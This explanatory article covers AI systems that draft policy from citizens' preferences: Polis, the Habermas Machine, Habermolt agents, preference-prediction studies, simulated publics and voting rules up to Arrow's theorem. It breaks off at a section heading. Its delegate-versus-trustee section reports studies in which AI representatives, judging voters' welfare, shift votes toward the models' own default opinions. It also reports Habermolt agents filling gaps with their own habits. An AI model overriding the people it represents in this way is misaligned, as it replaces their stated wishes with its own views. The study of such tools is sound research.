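# AI-drafted policy proposals that balance individual preferences: how they work and which political tasks must stay with people

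## What it means for a model to draft policy from individual preferences

An AI-drafted policy proposal is written by a language model from the stated views of many people and is meant to be acceptable to most of them. The idea combines social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, with deliberative democracy, a school of political thought which holds that citizens should exchange reasons before they decide. Early systems appeared in 2022 and 2023, and researchers have since tested them on questions including abortion policy and the voting age.

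The drafting model is the language model that writes the text. It can produce a group statement, which expresses what the members of a group can jointly endorse, such as "we would accept fewer cars in the centre if the buses were better". It can also produce a policy proposal, which commits somebody to a course of action and specifies who does what and on what terms. For example, a proposal might commit the council to closing the station road to through traffic on Saturdays for six months and paying for a bus every ten minutes during the trial. People who would sign the statement may still disagree about the proposal.

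### A town and its traffic

In January 2022, residents of Harrogate, a town in the north of England, were arguing over the Station Gateway, a plan to rebuild the streets around the railway station and add cycle lanes. The Crowd Wisdom Project ran a six-day online poll in which residents could write short statements and vote on one another's. According to Harrogate News' *Outcome of polis poll on Harrogate Gateway Project released* (2022), 465 people cast 23,733 votes on 223 statements. They fell into two camps, supporters who expected a more attractive town with more walking and cycling, and opponents who expected worse congestion. Both camps wanted more buses, a park-and-ride, more trees and better consultation. They agreed less strongly that the council should try out the road layout before settling on it. Because the voters chose to take part, the size of each camp is weak evidence of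 opinion across the town.

The poll produced a list of popular sentences, but the dispute continued. The Stray Ferret's *New online poll invites public to have their say* describes another poll on whether the scheme, by then priced at £14.6 million, should go ahead. Suppose the council had instead asked each resident to write a paragraph and given the paragraphs to a drafting model. The work would then have six steps.

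1. Collect views. Residents write freely, answer questions, or vote on sample statements.
2. Predict reactions to new options. Nobody has asked residents about a Saturday trial closure, so a model estimates from each person's paragraph how that person would judge one. This estimate is a preference prediction.
3. Generate drafts, perhaps dozens, which combine the residents' wishes in different ways.
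4. Select among the drafts with an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual preferences into one collective choice or ranking.
5. Make the chosen draft workable. Someone has to find the money and the legal power, and check that the buses can turn round.
6. Ratify it. The council, or the voters, make it binding or throw it out.

The steps don't strictly follow their numbered order. A model needs a draft before it can predict anyone's reaction to it, and it needs some idea of likely reactions before it can write a promising draft, so the second and third steps usually alternate. The fifth step can also undo part of the fourth. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a single statement from a set of opinions and found that none was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to draft from. The comparison covered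 only ten deliberations and used language models as judges, but the tension is easy to recognise, because people sign vague statements more readily than specific ones.

Ratification has the longest history of the six, because human citizens' panels also end with it. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who reviewed such panels for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, found that the great majority were advisory. The public authority owes participants a response and an explanation, but it does not have to accept their recommendations.

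### What the model works from

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. Further training, or instructions alone, can adapt it to other tasks, and policy drafting relies on two of them, writing and scoring. In writing, the model produces a draft from the residents' comments. In scoring, it uses one resident's comments to estimate how much that resident would agree with a given draft.

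A café owner might write that deliveries have to arrive before nine but that fewer cars at lunchtime would be welcome. A good scoring model would predict that the owner would rate a street closure from ten till four highly and a round-the-clock closure poorly, although the owner mentioned neither. The model bases this estimate on the owner's words and on patterns in its training text, and it may be less accurate for some people than for others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that models may misread people who write in non-standard English or who struggle to put their views into words.

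A preference here is either a ranking of the options (trial closure first, more buses second, no change third) or a number for each option that measures strength of support. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses numbers. Each person *i* has a utility function *u*ᵢ that assigns a number *u*ᵢ(α) to every possible statement α, including statements that nobody has written yet. Numbers carry more information than rankings. If the café owner scores the three options 9, 8 and 1 and a commuter scores them 6, 5 and 4, their rankings are identical, but the scores show that the third option is much worse than the others for the owner and only slightly worse for the commuter.

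Scores carry more information than rankings, but adding them up assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* calls questionable. Adding up scores also rewards people who exaggerate. For these reasons, some systems predict scores and then convert them to rankings before counting.

Neither form records why a person holds the preference. Two residents may both put a bus lane first, one because their child has asthma and the other because she drives a bus and is tired of running late. A draft that replaces the lane with electric buses might satisfy the first but not the second. Reasons therefore matter to a drafting model even when they aren't part of the final count, because they indicate which substitutes a person would accept.

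A person's interest is what would leave them better off, whether or not they realize it, so it can conflict with their preference. A shopkeeper may oppose a street closure because she believes her customers drive. If most of them walk from the station, the closure might raise her takings, and a model that drafted policy to serve her interest would override her preference.

Preferences are also less fixed than a table of scores suggests. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) stress in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that what people say they want depends on the options in front of them, the wording of the question and the setting. A secret ballot, which shields voters from pressure, can give a different result from a public one, which makes them answerable to their neighbours, and neither result has a better claim to be the group's real will. For Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*,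 deliberation differs from counting preferences because participants revise their views when they have to justify them to others. A system that drafts policy from statements collected before any discussion misses these revisions.

### Four degrees of delegation

At the lowest degree of involvement, the model summarises thousands of comments as themes, points of agreement and points of conflict, while people write the options and choose among them. Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool of this sort, an "AI Reflector", which prompts people to think over their own opinions and then describes where the group agrees and where it cannot. A closely related tool is an assistant that informs people as they write. The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) describes a trial in which two small panels of residents in the north of England wrote climate proposals, 15 people with an AI assistant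 and 14 without. The panel with the assistant produced 18 proposals and the other produced 24. Council officers and a researcher rated the proposals without knowing which panel had written which.

At the next level, the model proposes text that no participant wrote, and people accept, amend or reject it. Two examples are the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements, and the system that Fish and colleagues built.

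At the third degree, the model acts as an AI representative, stating opinions or casting votes on behalf of one particular person. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) sketches the full version, in which every citizen has an agent that votes on every piece of legislation and decides how much freedom to give it. Low and colleagues put a smaller version, Habermolt, on the public web. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of the answers. At intervals, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion and ranks the candidate statements. The Schulze rule, a voting method based on head-to-head majorities, then determines the winner. Users can correct anything afterwards, and a weekly email points them to the action that looks most likely to misrepresent them.

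By May 2026 Habermolt had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from interviews). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. This pattern suggests that when agents knew too little about their users, the model filled the gaps with its own habits, though similar wording does not prove that an agent misrepresented anyone.

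At the fourth degree, the model decides. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which the computer Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then determines who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud retell it as a warning and oppose any binding use of such tools.

Proposing and voting are less distinct than they sound, because a model can use the same prediction of a person's preferences for both. The Habermas Machine ranks its drafts on each participant's behalf, but only to narrow a long list to a few finalists, which the participants then rank themselves. Even so, no one sees the drafts the model discards. In Habermolt, the agent's ranking counts as the user's vote unless the user steps in.

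### Assemblies, Polis and augmented democracy

Citizens' assemblies already do most of this work without a model. A lottery picks a cross-section of the public, who hear experts, argue and write recommendations. Oxfordshire asked an assembly nearly the same question that Harrogate had asked in its poll. Oxfordshire County Council (2025) reports that 34 residents took part in February and March 2025, and the council's *Citizens' assembly* page gives the commitment as 45 hours across nine sessions. Oxford Clarion's *Citizens’ Assembly votes for “a car-free city centre”* reports overwhelming support among members for taking cars out of central Oxford and 97% support for better park-and-ride.

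Citizens' assemblies are expensive and involve few people. Oxfordshire County Council set aside £150,000 for its assembly. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė put the average cost at about €1.8 million for a full citizens' assembly and about €67,000 for the smaller citizens' jury, which has 34 members on average. Preparation alone often takes three months. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with just over 80,000 participants in total, an average of about 112 per process.

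By contrast, Polis, the software behind the Harrogate poll, gave up long discussion to include more people. It was first developed in 2012, according to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). Participants submit statements of up to 140 characters (Computational Democracy Project, *Polis*) and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software stores the votes as +1, −1 and 0 in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then compresses the grid into a two-dimensional map and sorts people who vote alike into two to five opinion groups.

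Polis then looks for statements that every group likes. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes), and it multiplies these estimates across groups. If there are two groups of 100 voters, a statement that 99 people in one group and 35 in the other agree with scores about 0.35. A statement that 65 people in each group agree with scores about 0.42, so it ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it overall. Taiwan's government used Polis this way when working out how to regulate Uber and Airbnb.

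In Harrogate the average voter judged 51 of the 223 statements, so more than three quarters of the grid was blank. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement, which is a very crude way to predict a preference. It can also only return statements that someone has written. It could show that both camps wanted a park-and-ride, but it could not write a scheme that combined one with a trial closure.

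The third precursor, augmented democracy, started from voting. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed it in January 2018 and presented it at the TED conference that year, according to MIT Media Lab's *Augmented Democracy*. Each citizen would train a "digital twin", software that predicts how they would vote on a bill. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo argued that direct democracy is limited by people's attention rather than by communication technology. His example was Madrid, where residents could direct millions of euros of public spending, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. He wanted the experiments to stay unofficial and non-binding, and thought the software of the day was nowhere near good enough.

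*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) adds a second motive. Parties offer their policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one party's bus policy and another's tax policy cannot vote for them separately. In December 2023, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Tantum Collins called ballots "lossy bottlenecks" for much the same reason. Schneier's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* described an AI that votes continually in its owner's name as "still science fiction". Less than three years later, Habermolt was running on a small scale, with no binding results.

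### What language models added

Fish and colleagues name two obstacles that had kept voting theory away from open-ended questions. The first is that somebody has to list the options in advance. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered the status quo or a clean break, and voters could not choose anything in between, however popular it might have been. A language model can write the missing option. The second obstacle, which follows from the first, is that a ballot cannot record anyone's opinion of an option that did not exist when the ballot was printed. Language models estimate that opinion from free text, so a resident's paragraph about deliveries and lunchtimes can stand in for answers to questions nobody asked.

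Their framework turns these two abilities into two queries. A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns the person's utility for it. A generative query takes a group of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement that makes the *r*-th highest utility in the group as large as possible. Choosing *r* is a political choice, made before the model writes anything, because it determines how many people the draft has to please. For Harrogate's 465 voters, setting *r* to 465 produces the draft that leaves the least satisfied voter as satisfied as possible, which will tend to include only what everyone can accept. Setting it to 233 produces the draft that best pleases a bare majority, whatever the other 232 think. Setting it to 1 produces the draft that pleases a single voter as much as possible.

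## Collecting preferences and predicting the unstated ones

To write the draft that best pleases a bare majority in Harrogate, a system must estimate how each resident would judge a text none of them has read. It can base that estimate only on what people have already told it, and every method of asking loses some information about their preferences.

### What each method of asking loses

Residents who answer in free text choose what to mention. The café owner who wrote about deliveries and lunchtime traffic left out cycle lanes, and a model can't infer from the text whether the owner is indifferent to them or didn't think of them. But free text keeps reasons and conditions ("a closure would be fine if the buses came more often") that more structured answers drop.

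With ratings, everyone answers the same question, so the answers are easier to compare. But *AI-assisted rational decision-making* discusses a seven-point scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" and points out that the steps on such a scale may not be equal, which makes it harder to compare one person's score with another's. Liking is also only part of how people value an outcome. For example, a driver can dislike a parking charge and still think the town should have one.

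In a pairwise choice, a person picks one of two proposals instead of rating each on a scale. This takes seconds, but the answer doesn't show whether the preference was strong or slight, or whether the person could accept either proposal. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* proposals, so 67 proposals make 2,211 pairs, and someone who answers 33 of them has covered 1.5%.

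According to *Democracy on Mars 3*, a ballot records which option a voter prefers, but not why, what the voter would give up for it, or whether the opinion rests on long-held expertise or that morning's news. A language model could interview very many people at once and ask follow-up questions about all of this. Detail is lost afterwards, when the conversation is condensed into a record that a system can use. On Habermolt, as Low and colleagues describe it, the agent that conducts the interview also decides which answers to keep.

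### From recorded choices to new proposals

A model can predict unstated preferences because preferences come in patterns. People who want a bus lane often want a park-and-ride too, and the model's training text contains many people arguing for both. The simplest way to use these patterns is to put a person's record and the new proposal into the model's instructions and ask how that person would respond. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights on thousands of recorded choices until it learns which descriptions of people go with which choices.

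The record used to predict a person's preferences may include their earlier choices, or only traits such as age, education and political leaning. With traits alone, the model predicts what people with those traits tend to choose, so two residents with the same profile get the same prediction even if they disagree.

*Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test of this approach on real policy choices, also described in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had each model predict the other half's choices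 from their traits. They showed the models every training pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour options based on their position.

LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%. BERT, a smaller model of an older type, predicted 50.8%, about as good as a coin toss. The models are now several generations old, so these figures show what was possible in 2024 and are weak evidence about current systems.

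The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. They grouped the choices by the volunteer's leaning and by whose policy the volunteer chose, which gave 24 comparisons across the six models. The models scored higher than the bundle rule in 21 of them. For left-wing volunteers who chose one of Lula's policies, for example, every model scored at least 80% and the bundle rule scored 71%. The three exceptions all involved left-wing volunteers who chose one of Bolsonaro's policies. When both policies came from the same programme, the bundle rule could not make a prediction, and the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time.

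The bundle rule is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores how popular each policy is. A model given half the volunteers' choices can learn which policies usually win and predict them regardless of who is choosing. Consistent with this explanation, Gudiño-Rosero also found that changing which traits the models received, such as education or location, made little difference to how well they estimated the whole group's preferences.

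The test was also easier than the task a drafting system faces. The people in the second half were new to the model, but it already had the first half's judgments of the same 67 policies. Nobody has yet judged a newly written proposal, so the headline figures don't measure how well a model would predict reactions to one.

All six models were also more accurate for liberal volunteers than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. These gaps appeared even when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of conservatives in the sample cannot explain them. Some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

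Predictions of the group as a whole gained most when few people had answered. The researchers gave each policy a win rate, the share of its contests that it won:

*W*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢⱼ + *w*ⱼᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times volunteers chose policy *i* over policy *j*. They then measured how closely the win rates from a small sample tracked those of all 267 volunteers, using *R*², which runs from 0 for no relationship to 100% for a perfect one. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, gave an *R*² of roughly 30%. Adding a model's predictions for some of the missing people raised it to about 75%. With a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions raised *R*² by only 7 to 10 percentage points. These figures don't measure how well the method predicts the preferences of the Brazilian public.

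### Why complex ballots do worse

Choosing between two policies is about the simplest kind of vote. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted differently when the voting method or the order of the options changed. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) then tested the effect of the ballot on a much larger scale, with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections. They gave a language model a description of each real voter, drawn from survey answers or registration data, told it to fill in that voter's ballot, and compared its choices with the voter's own.

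The models matched 84.5% of individual choices in the American national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Their agreement with real voters was much lower in the Swiss town of Aarau, which let residents decide how to spend a public budget in 2023. It averaged 5.7% on those ballots and 28% on a survey that asked the same town about hypothetical projects.

These percentages don't share a baseline, since random guessing gets half the answers right in a two-way race and far fewer on a ballot with many projects. Still, the Aarau result is poor. This may be because a voter's political profile is much more useful for predicting a choice between a Democrat and a Republican than for predicting whether that voter would put four of ten points on a playground and three on a street festival. When Majumdar and colleagues removed the voters' attitudes to different kinds of project from the descriptions,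 agreement fell by 18.1%, the largest drop for any category of information. Removing their political interests reduced agreement by only 3.5%.

The models were also less consistent than the people they imitated. When the ballot format changed, for instance from picking a single project to spreading points over several, human voters made consistent choices 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini. A system that relies on such predictions can therefore attribute different preferences to a person depending on the ballot format, even when the person's own preferences have barely changed.

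A conventional neural network trained on the same traits outperformed the language models by 1.7% on individual choices and 2.9% on collective ones. Language models offer no gain in accuracy when the options are fixed and past votes are plentiful. Their advantage for drafting is that they can work from the text of a proposal nobody has voted on.

Simulated voters matched real ones much better in their collective results than in their individual choices. Under two proportional rules, agreement between the projects chosen by real and simulated voters averaged 69.9%. One of these rules, equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. The usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, produced considerably less agreement, even after the researchers adjusted for equal shares funding more projects.

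A similar list of winners is weak evidence that the models represented anybody accurately, because equal shares lets cheap projects win with little support, which makes the list hard to change. Majumdar and colleagues found that the method kept 84% of its winners in Aarau even when 80% of the voters stayed away.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried models as stand-ins for people likely to abstain because of low political engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions. These stand-ins restored more of the original result than stand-ins for randomly chosen absentees. But everyone treated as an abstainer had actually voted, because the researchers needed real ballots for comparison, and people who never vote may be harder to predict. The researchers do not propose replacing abstainers with models, and they exclude people who abstain on purpose.

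### Standing in for one person

If poor individual predictions can leave the collective result almost unchanged, it is unclear whether an AI representative should be judged by its predictions or by the result. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) judges it by the result. A good representative leads the group to the same outcome it would have reached if the person had taken part.

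They consider the alternative of a clone that behaves exactly as the person would, and find this standard both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because much of what people write doesn't affect the outcome. If a resident writes "the buses are a joke", their representative can report that the service is unreliable without losing anything important. The standard is too lax because small errors can build up. If a representative slightly misstates an opinion in the first round, the group receives a slightly different draft, and everyone responds to that draft in the second round.

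To make the criterion exact, let *π*\* stand for the behaviour of the real participants and *π̃* for the behaviour of the group after models have replaced some or all of them. A procedure *τ*, such as a mediated discussion, turns either one into an outcome *ω*, and a function *Q* gives each participant's payoff from that outcome. The measure is

max over *τ* and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π*\*, *τ*], E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π̃*, *τ*] )

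where E is an average over the possible outcomes and *L* measures the gap between the two sets of payoffs. The smaller the result, the better the representation. Taking the maximum means that a representative has to perform well in every procedure under consideration, including the one that exposes it most.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants, in groups of three to five, each wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a group statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write each person's criticism from that person's opinion and the draft, then tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data.

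One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters generated a criticism that included this worry. The one with 1 billion generated a response that approved of the draft and praised its nuance, but left out the worry.

When fine-tuned models replaced one participant or the whole group, the estimated payoffs fell little or not at all. Models without fine-tuning did clearly worse on this measure. But on a second measure, in which another language model compared the final statements, replacing a single person made little difference whichever model was used. This was probably because the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest.

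This shows a weakness in testing representatives by outcomes. If a procedure ignores a person, any representative passes the test, because nothing it writes can change the result. Yet a dissenter may still want somebody to make their objection, even if it never reaches the final text. The formula guards against this weakness by covering many procedures, but the experiment used only one. The representatives also wrote only the criticisms, while the participants gave their own opinions, and the payoffs were estimated by a model rather than by the participants. Jarrett and colleagues intend such representatives for simulations that help people improve a procedure before using it, not as substitutes for human accountability.

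Habermolt's agents also write the opinions and enter debates while their users are away. Jarrett and colleagues' test can't be used there because nobody knows how the debate would have gone if the users had taken part. Low and colleagues instead measured how alike the opinions were, using software that turned each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists. On this measure, where 1 is the highest possible similarity, opinions written from memory scored 0.745 and opinions that followed an interview scored 0.649, the gap mentioned earlier.

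Some users connect agents that they run themselves, presumably on a wider range of models. The 107 opinions from those agents were just as alike, at 0.747, which makes it less likely that the sameness comes from the tendencies of one model. Opinions based on more stored information weren't more varied either. If anything, they were slightly closer to the rest (a correlation of +0.15).

Similarity is a rough guide to accuracy, because people who agree ought to receive similar opinions, and users who complete an interview on a topic may already have more unusual views about it. Even so, the results count against the hope that a representative improves as it stores more about its user. Low and colleagues cannot tell whether the detail is lost in the interview, in choosing what to store, in writing the opinion, or when the agent decides which debates it knows enough to join. Few users correct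 an opinion, so most of these losses probably stay in the record.

The platform uses a cruder guess for rankings. When a new candidate statement appears in a debate, it inserts the statement in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking. Until the agents next review the debate, the statement stays there, and the count includes preferences that neither the user nor the agent has expressed.

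### Mirroring wishes or judging interests

So far, a good prediction has meant one that matches what the person would say. Political theorists use the term "delegate" for a representative who does what constituents would say they want. A trustee instead does what he or she judges best for them. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would represent them this way. If a shopkeeper opposes a street closure that would raise her takings, a delegate would vote against it, but a trustee might vote for it.

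Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four language models play both parts for 100 fictional American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no, and voted for the higher total. In one version they scored each option from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods and added up the scores:

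*U*(*α*) = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later periods get. Suppose a model estimates the shopkeeper's welfare over six five-year periods. If the street closes, she scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each of the next five. If it stays open, she scores 55 in every period. With *α* at 1, the closure wins by 390 to 330. With *α* at 0.3, it loses by about 70 to 79. Whoever sets *α* therefore decides her vote in this example, since the welfare estimates are the same in both cases.

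The study covered ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage and more immigration, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. It also recorded each model's default, meaning its answer when it had no voter to represent. On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted more in line with that default. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Support for more immigration, averaged over the four models, rose from 59% to 92%.

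Most of the movement came from Republican and lower-income voters. Among Republicans, agreement with the models' defaults on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%, while among Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning less than $50,000 a year, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning more than $100,000. Trusteeship therefore changed votes most among people who initially disagreed with the models' defaults.

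The case for trustees rests on the five policies with expert agreement. On these, votes in line with the experts rose from 68% to 87% among Republicans, and average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on all five, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that reasoned carefully about each voter's welfare from one that reverted to its default opinion. Reversion is hard to rule out given the contested policies, where the defaults tended to be liberal and there was no agreed answer.

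Another limit is that GPT-4o invented the 100 voters, so no real person can confirm that a delegate predicted their votes correctly or that a trustee served their interests. Fulay and colleagues want any shift towards trusteeship made explicit to users, and they warn that a widespread shift would give a great deal of power to the companies that supply the models. The delegate is the safer starting point for a system that drafts policy from people's preferences, because a person can recognise and correct a misreported wish more easily than a mistaken judgment about their welfare in thirty years.

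### When the public is simulated

Governments are also turning to models of communities whose members, unlike Habermolt's users, haven't signed up and may never learn that they were simulated. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) gives the examples of predicting how rural voters would react to climate legislation and how a neighbourhood would respond to new zoning rules. These simulated publics consist of artificial personas that developers build from surveys, interviews or demographic data.

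Predicting the public's views accurately would not be enough to make the practice acceptable. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* describes a hypothetical case in which officials tell residents that a model predicted their views and nobody asked for them. Many residents would reasonably wonder whether anyone had heard them.

Some uses require less accuracy from the simulation. In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) suggest that policymakers use predictions to look for likely objections and to check their own beliefs about what the public will accept. A wrong prediction then only wastes some attention, provided that officials still consult people before deciding. Emergency planners made a similar distinction in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025). One of them explained that their policy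 was to protect life and property, and that simulations did not change that policy but improved the procedures for carrying it out.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that even well-meant uses of simulations need firm limits. An accurate model of a crowd at a large event can help to plan an evacuation, but it can also help an attacker to cause the most harm. Inaccuracies are hard to detect, because a government that adopts one policy never observes what would have happened under the others. They propose three preconditions.

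- Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. The historical data that might serve to check it often reflects past discrimination, so developers should also test it against the community's own account of its experience and disclose what it cannot capture. If they can't do this, they should leave the group out and record the omission prominently.
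- Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Members should help to choose the scenarios, the behavioural assumptions and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model. They should then see the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them.
- Every simulation needs someone to answer for it. The official record should name who commissioned it, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the body that commissioned it should not control the validation. People affected by the resulting policy need a way to challenge its use.

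Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish a report on each simulation and keep it up to date. The report would cover how they built and checked the simulation, who should interpret the results, and how earlier uses turned out.

Nobody has yet shown that following these proposals prevents the harms they describe. They would also remove much of the appeal of simulating the public, which is to save the time and expense of consulting real people. A council that brought in residents to design the model, test it and dispute its results would already have gathered many of the people whose opinions it meant to predict. The council could still use the simulation to test more variants of a proposal than residents would be willing to read.

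## Rules for combining preferences, and what no rule can do

Even if a council knew exactly how every resident would judge every draft, it would still need an aggregation rule to choose one. Reasonable rules can lead to different policies from the same preferences.

### One town, different winners

A hypothetical town of 100 residents has three options for its centre: a car ban (A), no change (B) and limits on driving at peak hours (C). Fifty-five residents value the ban at 10, the limits at 6 and no change at 0. The other 45 value no change at 10, the limits at 4 and the ban at 0.

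| Option | Each of the 55 | Each of the 45 | Total | Lowest score | Product of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: car ban | 10 | 0 | 550 | 0 | 0 |
| B: no change | 0 | 10 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| C: peak-hour limits | 6 | 4 | 510 | 4 | about 10⁷⁰ |

Majority rule picks the ban, because 55 residents prefer it to each alternative. The utilitarian rule, which adds up the scores, also picks the ban. The egalitarian rule picks the option that is best for whoever does worst under it. Nobody scores below 4 under the limits, and the other two options each leave somebody at 0, so the limits win. They also win under the Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the scores. A single 0 makes the product zero for each of the other two options, but the limits would beat the ban even if every 0 were a 1, with a product of about 10⁷⁰ against 10⁵⁵.

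The egalitarian and Nash rules can also pick different options. They do if we add a fourth option, D, a car ban with permits for deliveries and disabled drivers, which the 55 value at 8 and the 45 at 3. The egalitarian rule still picks the limits, because their lowest score is 4 and D's is 3. The Nash rule switches to D, because D multiplies 55 of the limits' scores by 4/3 and divides the other 45 by 4/3, which makes its product (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, times as large. D also has the highest total, 575, while majority rule still picks the outright ban. Since the rules pick different options from the same scores, a council's promise to "balance" its residents' preferences is indefinite until the council names a rule.

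Each rule has a well-known drawback. Majority rule ignores strength of feeling, so the ban would beat the limits by the same 55 to 45 if its supporters valued the limits at 9.9. Adding scores lets small gains for many people outweigh a heavy loss for a few. The egalitarian rule does the reverse. It would prefer an option worth 4.1 to everybody over the limits, although 55 residents would lose 1.9 each so that 45 could gain 0.1. The Nash rule is a compromise between the two, but it gives anyone close to zero something like a veto. (The proportional veto core takes another approach and gives groups blocking power that grows with their size.)

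All four rules also use only people's preferences. Some of the 45 may value the ban at 0 because they would have to park further away, and others because they can't walk from the bus stop to the pharmacy. The rules treat those zeros alike. The economist Amartya Sen called the view behind this "welfarism", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) shows the problem with an example. Taking money from rich Peter to give to poor Paul produces the same pattern of preferences as taking it from poor Peter to give to rich Paul, since each man prefers having more. A strictly welfarist rule must therefore judge the two transfers alike. A council that cares about such differences has to account for them separately, for instance through a legal right of access.

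### Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid the question of what a 6 means, but a rule that uses only rankings has problems of its own. Suppose the town's residents split into three groups. Thirty-four residents put the ban first, the limits second and no change last. Thirty-three put the limits first, no change second and the ban last. The remaining 33 put no change first, the ban second and the limits last, because they think limits would confuse everyone.

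The town then prefers the ban to the limits by 67 to 33, the limits to no change by 67 to 33, and no change to the ban by 66 to 34. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever option wins, about two thirds of the town would rather have one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. An option that avoids it by beating every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner.

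The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other way of combining rankings would do better. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents in their modern form:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a group ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never a circle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
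- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference regardless of what the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

In 1951 Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, as the three-way split shows. The Borda rule fails the fifth. With three options, it gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. In the original 55/45 town, the ban gets 110 points, the limits 100 and no change 90. If 11 of the 45 move the limits above no change, the limits get 111 points and win, although nobody has changed how they rank the limits against the ban.

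Some political theorists, following William Riker, concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that Arrow's conditions are too strict. The first condition is the easiest to question, because real disagreements are often more orderly than a random collection of rankings. In the 55/45 town, the options form a line from least to most restrictive, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, there is never a majority circle and the middle voter's favourite wins. The three-way town has a circle because 33 residents put the middle option last.

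The encyclopedia cites evidence from Christian List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, even when they still disagree about which option is best. That gives a town a reason to let residents talk before a system collects their rankings. Discussion doesn't guarantee the pattern, though, because traffic plans that also cover parking charges and bus fares can't be ordered along a single line.

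### Strength of preference and the common scale

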